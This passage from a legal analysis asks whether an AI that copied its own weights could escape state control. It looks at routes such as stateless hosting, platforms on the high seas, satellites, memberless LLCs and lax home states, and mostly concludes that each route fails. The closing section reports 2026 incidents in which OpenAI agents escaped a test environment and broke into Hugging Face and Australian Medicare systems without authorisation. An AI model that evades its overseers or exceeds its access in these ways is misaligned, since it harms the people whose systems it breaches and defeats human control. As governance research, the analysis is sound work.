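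The European Union's own naval missions have mostly checked papers. Schuler (2026) counted six boardings by the end of August in *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*. On 13 November, an EU force in the Mediterranean found that the *Midag* was sailing under a false flag but let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). On 1 December, Spanish commandos boarded the *Soufia 1* from a helicopter about 70 nautical miles off Oman, ABC News reports in *EU naval force boards vessel in the Indian Ocean* (2026). They photographed the registration documents, and the mission confirmed that the ship had no flag, but it sailed on. gCaptain notes that the right to verify a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions.

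This record supports a right to board but does not settle what the boarding state may do next. The National Maritime Foundation thinks opinion is moving towards letting the boarding state choose how much jurisdiction to exercise. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues find no consistent practice. Russia calls the European seizures piracy, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law.

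A valid flag can block a prosecution even when the ship is in port. In December 2024, Finland detained the *Eagle S*, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, after damage to undersea cables. A Helsinki court dismissed the case in October 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, and Finland became liable for more than €190,000 of the defendants' costs.

A Russian flag did not prevent the United States from seizing the tanker *Bella 1*. The US Coast Guard tried to intercept the ship in the Caribbean on 20 December 2025, but it got away. Ten days later the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and by 1 January the ship was in the Russian register under a new name, *Marinera*. Russia gave it a naval escort. The United States seized it on 7 January with British help. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues argue that the seizure was unlawful, because the ship was Russian by then even if it had been stateless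 for a couple of days. Some American scholars defend the seizure as the end of a continuing pursuit. If the critics are right, the ship had the legal protection of a nationality when it was seized.

### How far the comparison with software goes

Having no nationality does not free a ship from the law, and it leaves the ship without a government that could object on its behalf. An AI that no state claims starts in the same position. The rule on switching flags would also make sense for software. If an AI told an Irish court that it belonged to Singapore and a Singaporean court that it belonged to Brazil, both courts could reasonably treat it as stateless.

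An AI's statelessness does not entitle every state to seize it wherever it runs. The reasoning in *Molvan* and *Marino-Garcia* applies only where no state has a right to complain. A navy that boards a tanker on the high seas enters nobody's territory, but on land there is always a state that can complain. In the worked case, every copy is on a machine in Ireland, Singapore or Brazil. If Canadian police broke into the Irish host's computers to delete the AI, Ireland could protest about what Canada had done on Irish soil, and Canada could not answer by pointing to the AI's lack of nationality. How strong the protest would be depends on the unsettled law about remote access. Ireland itself can act against the Irish copy without relying on the AI's statelessness.

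Even at sea, the rules fit software badly. The CCDCOE's *Law of the sea*, from NATO's research centre on cyber defence in Estonia, says it is unclear whether a state may exercise the right to board by cyber means. A ship is also a single object that a navy can escort into port, whereas police who seize the Irish copy leave two others running.

Ireland might know about its copy and refuse to act. For similar cases involving ships, the legal scholar Cavalcanti de Mello Filho has proposed that a flag state unwilling to control its ships may no longer insist that other states not interfere with them, although the registration stays valid. Deligiannis Virvos and colleagues reply that a neglectful flag state is still a flag state, so Article 110 gives no right to board. A similar argument about computers would be harder to defend, because it would have to override a state's authority over its own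 territory, which is stronger than its authority over a ship at sea.

States could agree by treaty that anyone may disable an AI nobody claims, but they have not. Until they do, an AI without a nationality is in much the same position as the tractor in Poland.

### Servers on the high seas, and HavenCo

An AI might instead look for a place that belongs to no state, most obviously the high seas. Article 87 of the law of the sea convention lists a freedom to build artificial islands and other installations there, but it opens the high seas to "all States", so a private builder has this freedom only through a state. Building a platform also doesn't create new territory. Putting the server on a ship doesn't help either, because the flag state's law covers everything aboard a flagged ship, including computers, and warships may board a ship without a flag.

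*Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), by the legal scholar James Grimmelmann, describes how entrepreneurs tried to run a data centre on Sealand, outside every established state. Roy Bates, a pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied an abandoned wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the English coast in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. In 1968 an English court declined to try a case about shots fired from the platform because it stood outside British territorial waters, which then extended three miles. No state has recognised Sealand, and in 1987 Britain extended its territorial sea to twelve nautical miles, which takes in the platform.

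In 2000 a group of Americans moved onto Sealand and founded HavenCo, which rented out server space there. They wanted a "data haven" for material that governments elsewhere would censor or shut down. HavenCo got a great deal of press attention but very few customers, most of them gambling sites. The founders fell out with one another and with the Bates family, who eventually took over the business. It was offline by the end of 2008.

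Britain never sent anyone to close HavenCo. Grimmelmann argues that the company failed because it had too little law to rely on, though others had assumed that governments had beaten it. It needed international law to recognise Sealand, because otherwise Britain could treat the platform as an odd structure in British waters. It also needed Sealand's law to protect it from Sealand's rulers, but when they turned on the company, no independent court existed to hear its complaint.

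An AI would have a version of the same problem. It needs electricity, a network connection and someone to replace broken parts, and on a private platform whoever controls the platform provides all three. An ordinary customer of a data centre in Dublin can at least sue if the owner cuts off service. HavenCo also relied on connections and supplies from the countries it was meant to escape, and those countries could have pressured the suppliers without going near the platform.

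### Satellites

No state may claim any part of space, just as none may claim the high seas. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 uses registration much as the law of the sea uses flags. Under Article VIII, the state that registers a space object retains "jurisdiction and control" over it, and over any personnel, while it is in space. If an American-registered satellite carries a computer running an AI, American law can apply to the satellite, the computer and the AI. This is true even if the AI has no nationality, just as American law can apply to a stateless stowaway on an American ship.

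Article VI adds that states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, and that the appropriate state must authorise and continually supervise the companies' activities. A separate 1975 convention requires launching states to register what they send up. States have not registered every satellite, and Article VIII does not cover unregistered ones. But the duty under Article VI applies whether or not a satellite is registered, and every launch takes place at a physical location.

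Against this background, *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a JURIST commentary by Vishal Sharma, makes the surprising claim that computing in orbit enters a "legal vacuum". Sharma predicts "Legal Ghost Ships", processors that no subpoena or audit can reach. Sharma argues that under Article VI the state that launches a satellite supervises it, but the data on it may be subject to privacy laws in India or Europe. No court on Earth can seize the satellite, according to Sharma, and the launching state has no treaty duty to enforce other countries' privacy laws. Sharma asks which regulator can issue a warrant if there is a data breach 500 kilometres up.

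Sharma concedes that the United States would keep "jurisdiction and control" over an American satellite. Those words appear in Article VIII, which the commentary never mentions, and they are hard to reconcile with a legal vacuum. Sharma describes an overlap between American and foreign law, like the one that already exists for computers on the ground.

The complaint about enforcement is better founded. A French regulator cannot enter a satellite or a data centre in Texas, so the move to orbit changes little for France. It changes more for the United States, whose marshals can enter a building in Texas but not a satellite. They can still enter the operator's offices, and satellites are commanded from the ground, so a court could put pressure on the operator, as the Pennsylvania judges did on Google. Sharma's worry would be more serious if an AI held the only key to a satellite, so that no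 company could command it.

Orbital computing was still mostly at the testing stage in late 2026, so it is not close to that. *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite* (Rojas, 2026) reports that on 1 October Google launched a prototype satellite, built with the company Planet, that carries four Google AI chips. One aim is to learn how the chips cope with radiation and the strain of launch. Google plans to run experiments on the satellite for a year, according to *Google is taking the data center race off-planet* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

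On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American communications regulator, authorised SpaceX to deploy up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports concerns from the Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society about collisions, damage to the atmosphere and interference with astronomy. The terms of the authorisation are also evidence that orbit is not a legal vacuum. According to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026), SpaceX must start deployment by November 2033, have a tenth of the satellites up by 2035 and half by November 2038. It must also report twice a year on how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation. The authorisation also covers the radio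 links SpaceX would use to command the satellites.

If the AI in the worked case rented space on one of these satellites and sent a fourth copy there, that copy would come under the jurisdiction of the United States, where the developer is waiting to get its model back.

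## Whether an AI could be a legal person with a home state of its choice

An AI without a nationality is in the same legal position as a tractor only as long as the law treats it as a thing. A company has no body either, but it has a home state, which its founders usually choose. If an AI could become a legal person in a similar way, it might choose the state with the weakest rules. It would then no longer be stateless, but its home state might do little to regulate it.

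### Things and persons

A legal person can own property, owe duties, sue and be sued. A thing can do none of this, so when a thing causes harm, the victim needs a person to sue. If a dog bites a postman, for example, the postman sues the owner. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, found that AI counts as a thing everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. In a 2024 Canadian case, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected this, as Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) note in *Law at the Speed of AI*.

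The law recognises human beings as natural persons because of what they are. Companies, which Alexander and colleagues call fictional persons, are persons only because a legal act creates them, and a court can dissolve them. Fictional persons need not resemble people. Indian law treats some Hindu idols as legal persons, and New Zealand gave that status to the Whanganui River in 2017, though a designated group of humans acts for each.

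A company's home state is normally the one under whose law its founders formed it. The International Court of Justice applied this rule in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), when it held that Belgium could not bring a claim over harm to a company formed in Canada, even if most of the shareholders were Belgian. Founders need not live or do business in the state they choose, so an AI that got control of a company would also get a home state of its choice.

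### A company with no human members

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software can already do this. His method uses the limited liability company (LLC), an American form of company that belongs to its "members". A contract called an operating agreement governs the LLC, and the founders can write almost anything into it. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

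1. A human founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC the machines that the software runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The company can still sign contracts, own property and go to court, but nobody inside it can overrule the software. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, Bayern, Burri and colleagues give the example of an online storage service that takes payment in cryptocurrency, rents space from firms such as Amazon and handles its customers automatically. The operating agreement can adopt the output of any program, so the software would not have to be intelligent.

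Bayern calls the result "a very close surrogate for legal personhood". It is only a surrogate because the legal person is the company. After step 3, the AI is the company's property, even though it runs the company.

The method fails for an ordinary American corporation, because its directors must be natural persons. LLCs have no such rule, but they may not be able to survive without members. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted with changes, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Fagan thinks the founder may be able to waive this rule. The Act bars an operating agreement from altering only certain grounds for dissolution, namely fraud, illegality and oppression, which suggests that the drafters left the 90-day rule open to change. New York allows 180 days, or another period set by the operating agreement. This supports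 the idea of a memberless LLC less than it seems to, because the period is meant to give the last member's representative time to continue the company and bring in a new member. Fagan considers it uncertain whether a memberless LLC can lawfully continue past the 90 days.

The lawyer Matt Scherer objects more broadly that even if the wording of the statutes allows memberless companies, courts would stop them as they stop other technical abuses. Bayern replies that lawyers once regarded the one-member company, now routine, as a loophole too. He also describes a version in which no company is ever without members. The founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Delaware's corporation law takes away the votes attached to such circular holdings, but LLC statutes typically do not. Alternatively, human members could stay on under an agreement that requires so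 many approvals for any change that they could never overrule the software. If either version works, the dispute over the 90 days matters little.

German law is less permissive. A German limited company can lose its only member by accident, for instance if that member dies and leaves the shares to the company. According to Bayern and colleagues, the prevailing view is that such a company may exist only for a transitional period before it is dissolved. One reason is that it has no body that can make decisions, but they think this argument is much weaker if software can make them. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement, in which a European limited company is the legal person and an AI directs its operations. Humans would remain formally liable, so this would be of little use to an AI trying to get away from them.

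The AI in the worked case could probably complete the first step by paying someone to act as founder. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states do not require an LLC to disclose its owners. Step 3 is harder, because the only people who could transfer the weights are the developer, who wants them back, and whoever copied them without permission. The company could hold the AI's earnings, but it would have no good claim to the AI.

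### Would the laxest state win?

Another American law professor, Lynn LoPucki, agreed that Bayern's method would work and was alarmed by it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), LoPucki argued that no state acting alone could stop software from taking control of companies. States compete for the fees they earn by registering companies, and a company can quickly switch its registration to another state without moving its operations. If Delaware banned software-controlled companies, they could re-register in a state that allowed them, and that state would collect the fees. Delaware would also have trouble enforcing its ban, because American states often do not know who controls the companies they register. LoPucki expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller is the greatest advantage.

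Some later events support this argument. In 2021 Wyoming began letting blockchain organisations register as LLCs managed by algorithm. Congress had just passed a law requiring most American companies to report their human owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

But choosing a home state only settles which law governs a company's internal affairs, such as who may vote and who may manage it. If a Wyoming company sells defective heaters in Ohio, Ohio law can still apply to the sale. Bayern accepts that a memberless LLC would be subject to outside regulation and to proceedings to dissolve it. The LLC could also lose lawsuits by default if its software could not hire a lawyer. Registration in a lenient state offers only a limited escape from other states' laws, as a flag of convenience does, and the escape is narrower on land because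 a company's business there is always in some state's territory.

States can also change their laws when companies leave to avoid them. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe this as a game in which a government regulates, companies comply or move, and the government then decides whether to extend its rules abroad, as the United States and the European Union did against foreign cartels. Lancieri and colleagues think companies move to escape regulation fairly rarely, partly because companies expect governments to respond this way. Other parts of their analysis support LoPucki's argument, because digital services can move more cheaply than factories and lenient states profit from hosting them, as Ireland has done with technology companies.

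These replies answer LoPucki's worry about companies changing their home state better than the worry about secrecy. A state cannot enforce a ban on software-controlled companies if it does not know which companies they are. It can still sue such a company or freeze its bank account, as it would with an anonymous company run by humans, but there may be no human controller to prosecute afterwards.

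### Organisations that claimed to be nobody

An AI could also register no company and leave its victims with nobody to sue. Some blockchain groups have tried something similar. In a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), members vote with digital tokens on how to run a shared program or spend a common fund. Many DAOs never registered as legal entities.

One of them, Ooki DAO, controlled software for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. Its founders ran the software through an ordinary LLC until 2021, when they handed control to the token holders. One founder told the community that when regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be unable to do anything because they had given it all away. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, sued the DAO for illegal trading.

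The DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the papers, so the CFTC submitted them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick, of the federal court in San Francisco, accepted this as valid service but also had the CFTC serve the two founders because they held tokens. He held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a category that also includes unregistered clubs. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment with a $643,542 penalty, a permanent trading ban and an order to take down the website.

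*Samuels v. Lido DAO* concerned the members' own liability. Andrew Samuels had lost money on tokens issued by Lido, a DAO that lets people earn returns on cryptocurrency. In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, refused to treat Lido as just a piece of software. On the facts alleged, people ran it together as a business for profit, which under California law makes them a general partnership even if they never meant to form one. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so the judge kept three investment firms that had allegedly helped run Lido in the case. He dismissed a fourth because Samuels had alleged too little about its role. The ruling was preliminary, and Samuels still had to prove the facts.

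Both decisions make it risky to run an organisation without registering it, since its members can lose the protection a company would have given them. But both apply only to organisations with members. An association is made up of people, and Fagan notes that a partnership has historically required at least two. The AI in the worked case has no token holders or partners. A court could allow notice through the AI's chat window, as in Ooki, but would still have no legal person to enter judgment against. The bank would have to sue someone else or find a way to proceed against the AI's property.

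### Laws against AI personality

Several American states have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah enacted House Bill 249, which forbids public bodies from granting or recognising legal personality for an AI.

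None of them clearly prevents Bayern's method, because an LLC is already a legal person and the method doesn't require the AI to become one. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, came closer to preventing it. Besides barring AI systems from being persons, the bill proposed to bar them from owning property and from serving as company directors or officers.

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The next year 285 politicians, researchers and other experts objected in an open letter. According to Alexander and colleagues, later reports have mostly warned against treating AI as human.

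### Two proposals for AI persons

Some scholars still want a form of personality for AI, though they disagree about its purpose. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personality as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. For example, an AI could be punishable without having a vote. Their central case is an AI that pays its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner has died. They argue that requiring every AI to have a responsible owner would not solve this, because owners die or hide behind anonymous companies.

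Leibo and colleagues propose to make the AI itself answerable. It would register and receive a title to do business, and a court that ruled against it could take away the title, seize its money or "arrest" its software. Other companies would refuse to deal with an AI that had lost its title. The authors recognise that a punished AI could clone itself and start again under a new name, as a dishonest trader closes one company and opens another. They suggest recording which AI created which, and requiring each to put up money that it would forfeit for misconduct. They also rely on the companies that supply AI models to refuse service to unregistered agents. That would not stop the AI in the worked case, which has its own copy of the weights, though hosts could still turn it away.

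Their model is the ship, which a court can seize and sell if its owner does not appear. Alexander and colleagues think this misreads maritime law. American courts have also heard cases against casks of wine, and nobody concluded that the casks had rights or duties. Such a case lets a court settle the rights of owners who are absent or unknown. If Alexander and colleagues are correct, a court could seize an ownerless AI without first making it a person. Legal personality might still help with money, because a thing cannot own a wallet. If the AI were a person, it could own the contents of its wallet, and its creditors could claim them.

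Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's AI systems as things. For future systems that resemble humans so closely that people want to marry them or leave them an inheritance, they tentatively favor "legal identity", the recognition that human beings normally receive when their birth is registered. Some advanced AIs would get an existence certificate instead of a birth certificate, and with it basic rights that the state could not simply withdraw. Alexander and colleagues argue that setting up a company around such an AI would not be enough, because the AI would still be a thing with no legal right to control "its" company, and the state could cancel the company's rights whenever policy required.

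### Does either status help an AI escape?

The AI in the worked case seems to remain within reach of the law whether it is a thing or a person. As a thing, it has no rights of its own against seizure, so if Irish police switch off the copy in Ireland, the host may complain about its machines and the developer about its weights, but the AI has no legal standing to object. As a person, it would have a home state and duties, and the bank could sue it directly.

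Even if the AI were a legal person, the bank might win and collect nothing. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) warns that manufacturers could use robot personality to pass their liability to a machine, and that damages from a person who owns nothing are "an empty formality". The AI in the worked case does, in practice, own the funds in its wallet, but only it can sign payments, and legal personality would not give the bank the key. Personality might even leave other victims worse off, if human developers used the AI's separate legal status to avoid paying.

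Legal identity could also make an AI harder to stop. If the AI were a legal person, a state might have to give it a hearing and show that deletion was necessary, instead of deleting it under an ordinary court order. Alexander and colleagues think the conflict between stopping an AI and respecting its rights is manageable, because a state might be able to pause the AI without violating its right to continued existence. A sympathetic home state could still protest about how other countries treated the AI. These protections would limit what a state could do to the AI, but the AI would still be subject to that state's law.

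### Would other states have to accept the choice?

Bayern argues that if one US state allowed a company with no members, the other states would almost certainly recognise it, because they leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state that formed it. Countries often recognise foreign companies too. The United States and Germany agreed to recognise each other's companies in a 1954 treaty, so a German court might have to decide whether the treaty covers a type of company that German law would not allow to exist for long.

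Courts have even accepted foreign legal persons that could not exist under their own law. In *Bumper Development v. Commissioner of Police* (1991), the English Court of Appeal allowed a ruined Hindu temple to sue in London for a stolen bronze statue. The temple was a legal person in India, and the court saw no public policy reason to turn it away, even though English law would not have treated a ruined English church as a legal person. An AI with foreign legal personality could make a similar argument. The argument would fail in Utah, where the law bars public bodies from recognising an AI as a person, and other places could reject it on public policy grounds.

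Other states would probably recognize an AI's legal identity and nationality less readily than company status. Alexander and colleagues expect individual states to set their own rules on registering AI systems, though they would prefer a process guided by the United Nations. No treaty requires other states to follow the most generous state's rules. The closest precedent is the *Nottebohm* case of 1955. Liechtenstein had given its nationality to a German businessman who had lived in Guatemala for decades, and later tried to bring a claim against Guatemala on his behalf. The International Court of Justice held that Guatemala did not have to recognize his nationality, because he had no genuine connection with Liechtenstein. In *Barcelona Traction* the court declined to apply such a strict test to companies, so an AI looking for a convenient home state would do better to control a company than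 to seek citizenship.

Recognition would not include immunity from local law. If the AI in the worked case set up a Wyoming LLC, Ireland could recognise the company and still order its server in Dublin switched off. The bank could also serve court papers more easily, because Wyoming requires every LLC to name a registered agent in the state to accept them.

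## Reaching an AI through the people and companies around it

A state that wants to stop a program usually orders a person or company to stop it. The order can go to whoever wrote the program, runs it, rents out the machine it runs on, moves its money or uses it, and most of these people and companies have an office or a bank account somewhere. In March 2023, for example, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to stop handling Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month while it made changes.

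States can also pressure payment firms and users. In August 2022 the US Treasury forbade Americans to deal with Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, then froze the USDC at the addresses on the Treasury's list. Circle can block its own tokens without the holder's key, so an AI that keeps its savings in USDC depends on an American company even if only the AI can sign payments. A state can't freeze bitcoin this way because it has no issuer.

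### Microsoft's server in Dublin

These methods work across borders only if a company must obey orders about things it keeps abroad. Microsoft contested that obligation for more than four years. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account in a drugs investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it held in the United States but not the emails, which were stored in Dublin, although its American staff could have retrieved them from the United States.

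A district judge ruled against Microsoft in 2014, and the Second Circuit reversed in 2016. The court reasoned that the Stored Communications Act mainly protects the privacy of stored messages, and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where Microsoft would collect them. The warrant would therefore apply an American statute in Ireland. The Pennsylvania judges who ruled on Google's scattered email in 2017 were not bound by this decision and did not follow it.

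Judge Gerard Lynch of the Second Circuit agreed with the result but was uneasy about it. Microsoft chose a data centre based on the country users gave when they signed up, and did not check their answers. Under the court's rule, an American could put his email out of reach of an American warrant by claiming to live in Ireland. An AI that picks its own servers could exploit such a rule far more thoroughly.

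The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, and the government obtained a new warrant under it, so the court dismissed the case as moot.

### What the CLOUD Act requires

The CLOUD Act requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored. It covers companies that carry messages or offer storage and processing to the public, if American courts have jurisdiction over them. That can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. If a German firm keeps its files with an American cloud company in Frankfurt, an American court can order the cloud company to produce them. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that China also compels its companies to answer government data requests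 wherever the data is.

A provider can hand over only what it has, and the Act does not require it to be able to decrypt its customers' data. If a self-running AI's memory and key are sealed inside a chip, the host may control the machine and still have nothing readable to disclose. The Act also covers only disclosure. A state can use it to obtain billing records, connection logs and perhaps a copy of the weights, but needs another legal power, such as an injunction or a sanctions order, to have the AI switched off. The host can obey such an order by cutting the power, even if it cannot read the AI's memory.

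### European orders, and orders that conflict

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, also covers data regardless of where it is stored. A prosecutor or judge in one member state can send a production order directly to a provider's establishment or legal representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency such as a threat to someone's life. A preservation order requires the provider to keep data for 60 days while the authorities prepare a request. A companion directive requires providers that serve people in the Union to name someone there who can receive these orders. Fines for noncompliance can reach 2 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover.

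If the AI in the worked case also defrauded a shop in Lyon, a French judge could order the Irish host to produce the AI's connection logs without first asking an Irish court. For more sensitive data, France would usually have to notify the Irish authorities, who could object on limited grounds. Like the CLOUD Act, the regulation is for collecting evidence, so France could not use it to have the Irish copy deleted. The Canadian bank cannot use the regulation because it covers only criminal investigations by member states.

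Such orders can conflict with other countries' laws. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not by itself justify sending personal data out of the EU unless an international agreement supports it, so the cloud company in Frankfurt may break European law by obeying the American court. Conversely, the Stored Communications Act generally forbids American providers to give the contents of messages to foreign governments that have no agreement with the United States.

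Both American and European law let a provider challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask the court to cancel an order if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has signed a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia were the first to sign one. For other countries, the provider has to rely on the court's general discretion to respect foreign law. Under the European regulation, a provider can object that the order conflicts with the law of a country outside the Union, but not merely because the data is stored there. If the issuing authority persists, a court in the authority's own state weighs the interests involved and each country's links to the case.

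In both systems, a judge of the state that issued the order decides whether the order should yield. That judge may well be fair, but the provider can still face two valid orders and be unable to obey both.

### Why hosts matter most for large models

Anyone can keep a small model on a laptop, where there is no hosting company to receive an order. A large model is harder to hide. One with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, while a very good consumer graphics card has about 32. Running it at a useful speed takes a server with several specialised chips, and such servers usually belong to companies.

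These machines are concentrated in a few countries. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that the United States has 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. The US share is higher for machines built for AI. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in their dataset and China had 15 per cent, though the dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI supercomputers.

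Counting data centres by location understates American influence, because American companies also run data centres in other countries. Richardson and colleagues call such companies "jurisdictional hooks", because their home state can reach a foreign data centre through them. They collected public information up to the third quarter of 2024 on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, together worth $360 billion, and recorded who operated them.

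| Operator of the non-US project | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in projects for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic operator in another country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign operator | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Investment is a rough stand-in for computing power, and the Chinese figures are probably too low because China publishes little. The main finding still seems sound. Many countries have built data centres at home to control them, but an American company runs much of that capacity.

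Since 19 November 2026 the United States has also used chips to regulate data centres abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been renting access abroad to Nvidia chips they could not import. The rule can affect a data centre in Malaysia with a Malaysian owner and no American staff, because American export controls still apply to goods after they leave the United States. States have long disputed whether international law allows this. When the United States tried in 1982 to stop European firms supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the European Community replied that goods have no nationality and that their origin gives a state no authority over whoever holds them abroad. In practice, a data centre that wants to buy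 more chips has a strong reason to comply.

States would find it harder to cut off a single AI than these figures suggest. Training a leading model takes an enormous cluster, but running one copy may take only one server, and companies in dozens of countries rent out servers. Some hosts also fall outside laws written for larger dangers. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* says Australia's critical infrastructure act covers AI facilities only if they serve the government or other critical infrastructure, and it recommends extending the act to all AI facilities.

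### The makers of Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash was close to the situation described in the escape argument. It pools many people's cryptocurrency and lets each person withdraw the same amount to a fresh address, which hides who paid whom. Its core is a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain. In May 2020 its founders gave up their power to change those programs, which have run ever since with no host that anyone could order to delete them.

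Two of the three founders still stood trial. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev, a Russian living in the Netherlands, in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted him of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He had argued that he could not control what people did with software that ran by itself. The court answered that the software worked exactly as he and his colleagues had designed it, and that they had chosen not to build in any real barrier to criminals. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 he left custody with an electronic tag to prepare his appeal.

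Roman Storm, an American citizen living in Washington State, went on trial in New York in July 2025. Prosecutors emphasised what the founders had kept, including a website through which most people used the service. The jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. He asked the judge to set the conviction aside, and in March 2026 prosecutors said they wanted to retry him on the other two charges. The third founder, Roman Semenov, faces the same American charges, but the United States has not managed to arrest him.

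Courts could therefore try the makers of software that nobody could stop, as long as they could reach the makers. Neither the trials nor the sanctions stopped the software, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025 after an appeal court ruled in *Van Loon* that the unchangeable programs were nobody's property. The Dutch court's reasoning also applies less strongly to an AI, because the founders of Tornado Cash knew in detail what their programs would do, whereas the developer of an AI agent may not foresee how it will carry out a task.

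A mixing service with an ordinary operator is an easier target. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the mixing service Bitcoin Fog. The court found that the government had adequately tied his conduct to Washington, where he stood trial.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to do so, but each had a known company behind it.

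OpenAI first disclosed on 21 July that an agent had got out of a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore in *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. Hugging Face, which is based in New York, hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI had been testing how well a combination of its models could hack, according to Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). On 30 July, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* that the agent had also accessed four other public services.

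American officials responded mainly by talking about intent. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the FBI had not announced an investigation by 24 September. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Attorney General Todd Blanche made a broader promise to investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation. Legal experts told the Associated Press that prosecutors would face a very high burden because nothing suggested that the companies had designed the models to break into other networks.

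The Australian case crossed a border. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs.

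On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff did not notice it until the following afternoon. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email.

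Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 23 September. Holmes reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* that Australia was checking whether the agent had entered other government systems. Combs (2026) reported in *OpenAI 'will face legal consequences' after hack, Australia's PM says* that Albanese also said OpenAI would face legal consequences. Five days later, the company apologised. It admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during training and evaluation. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short".

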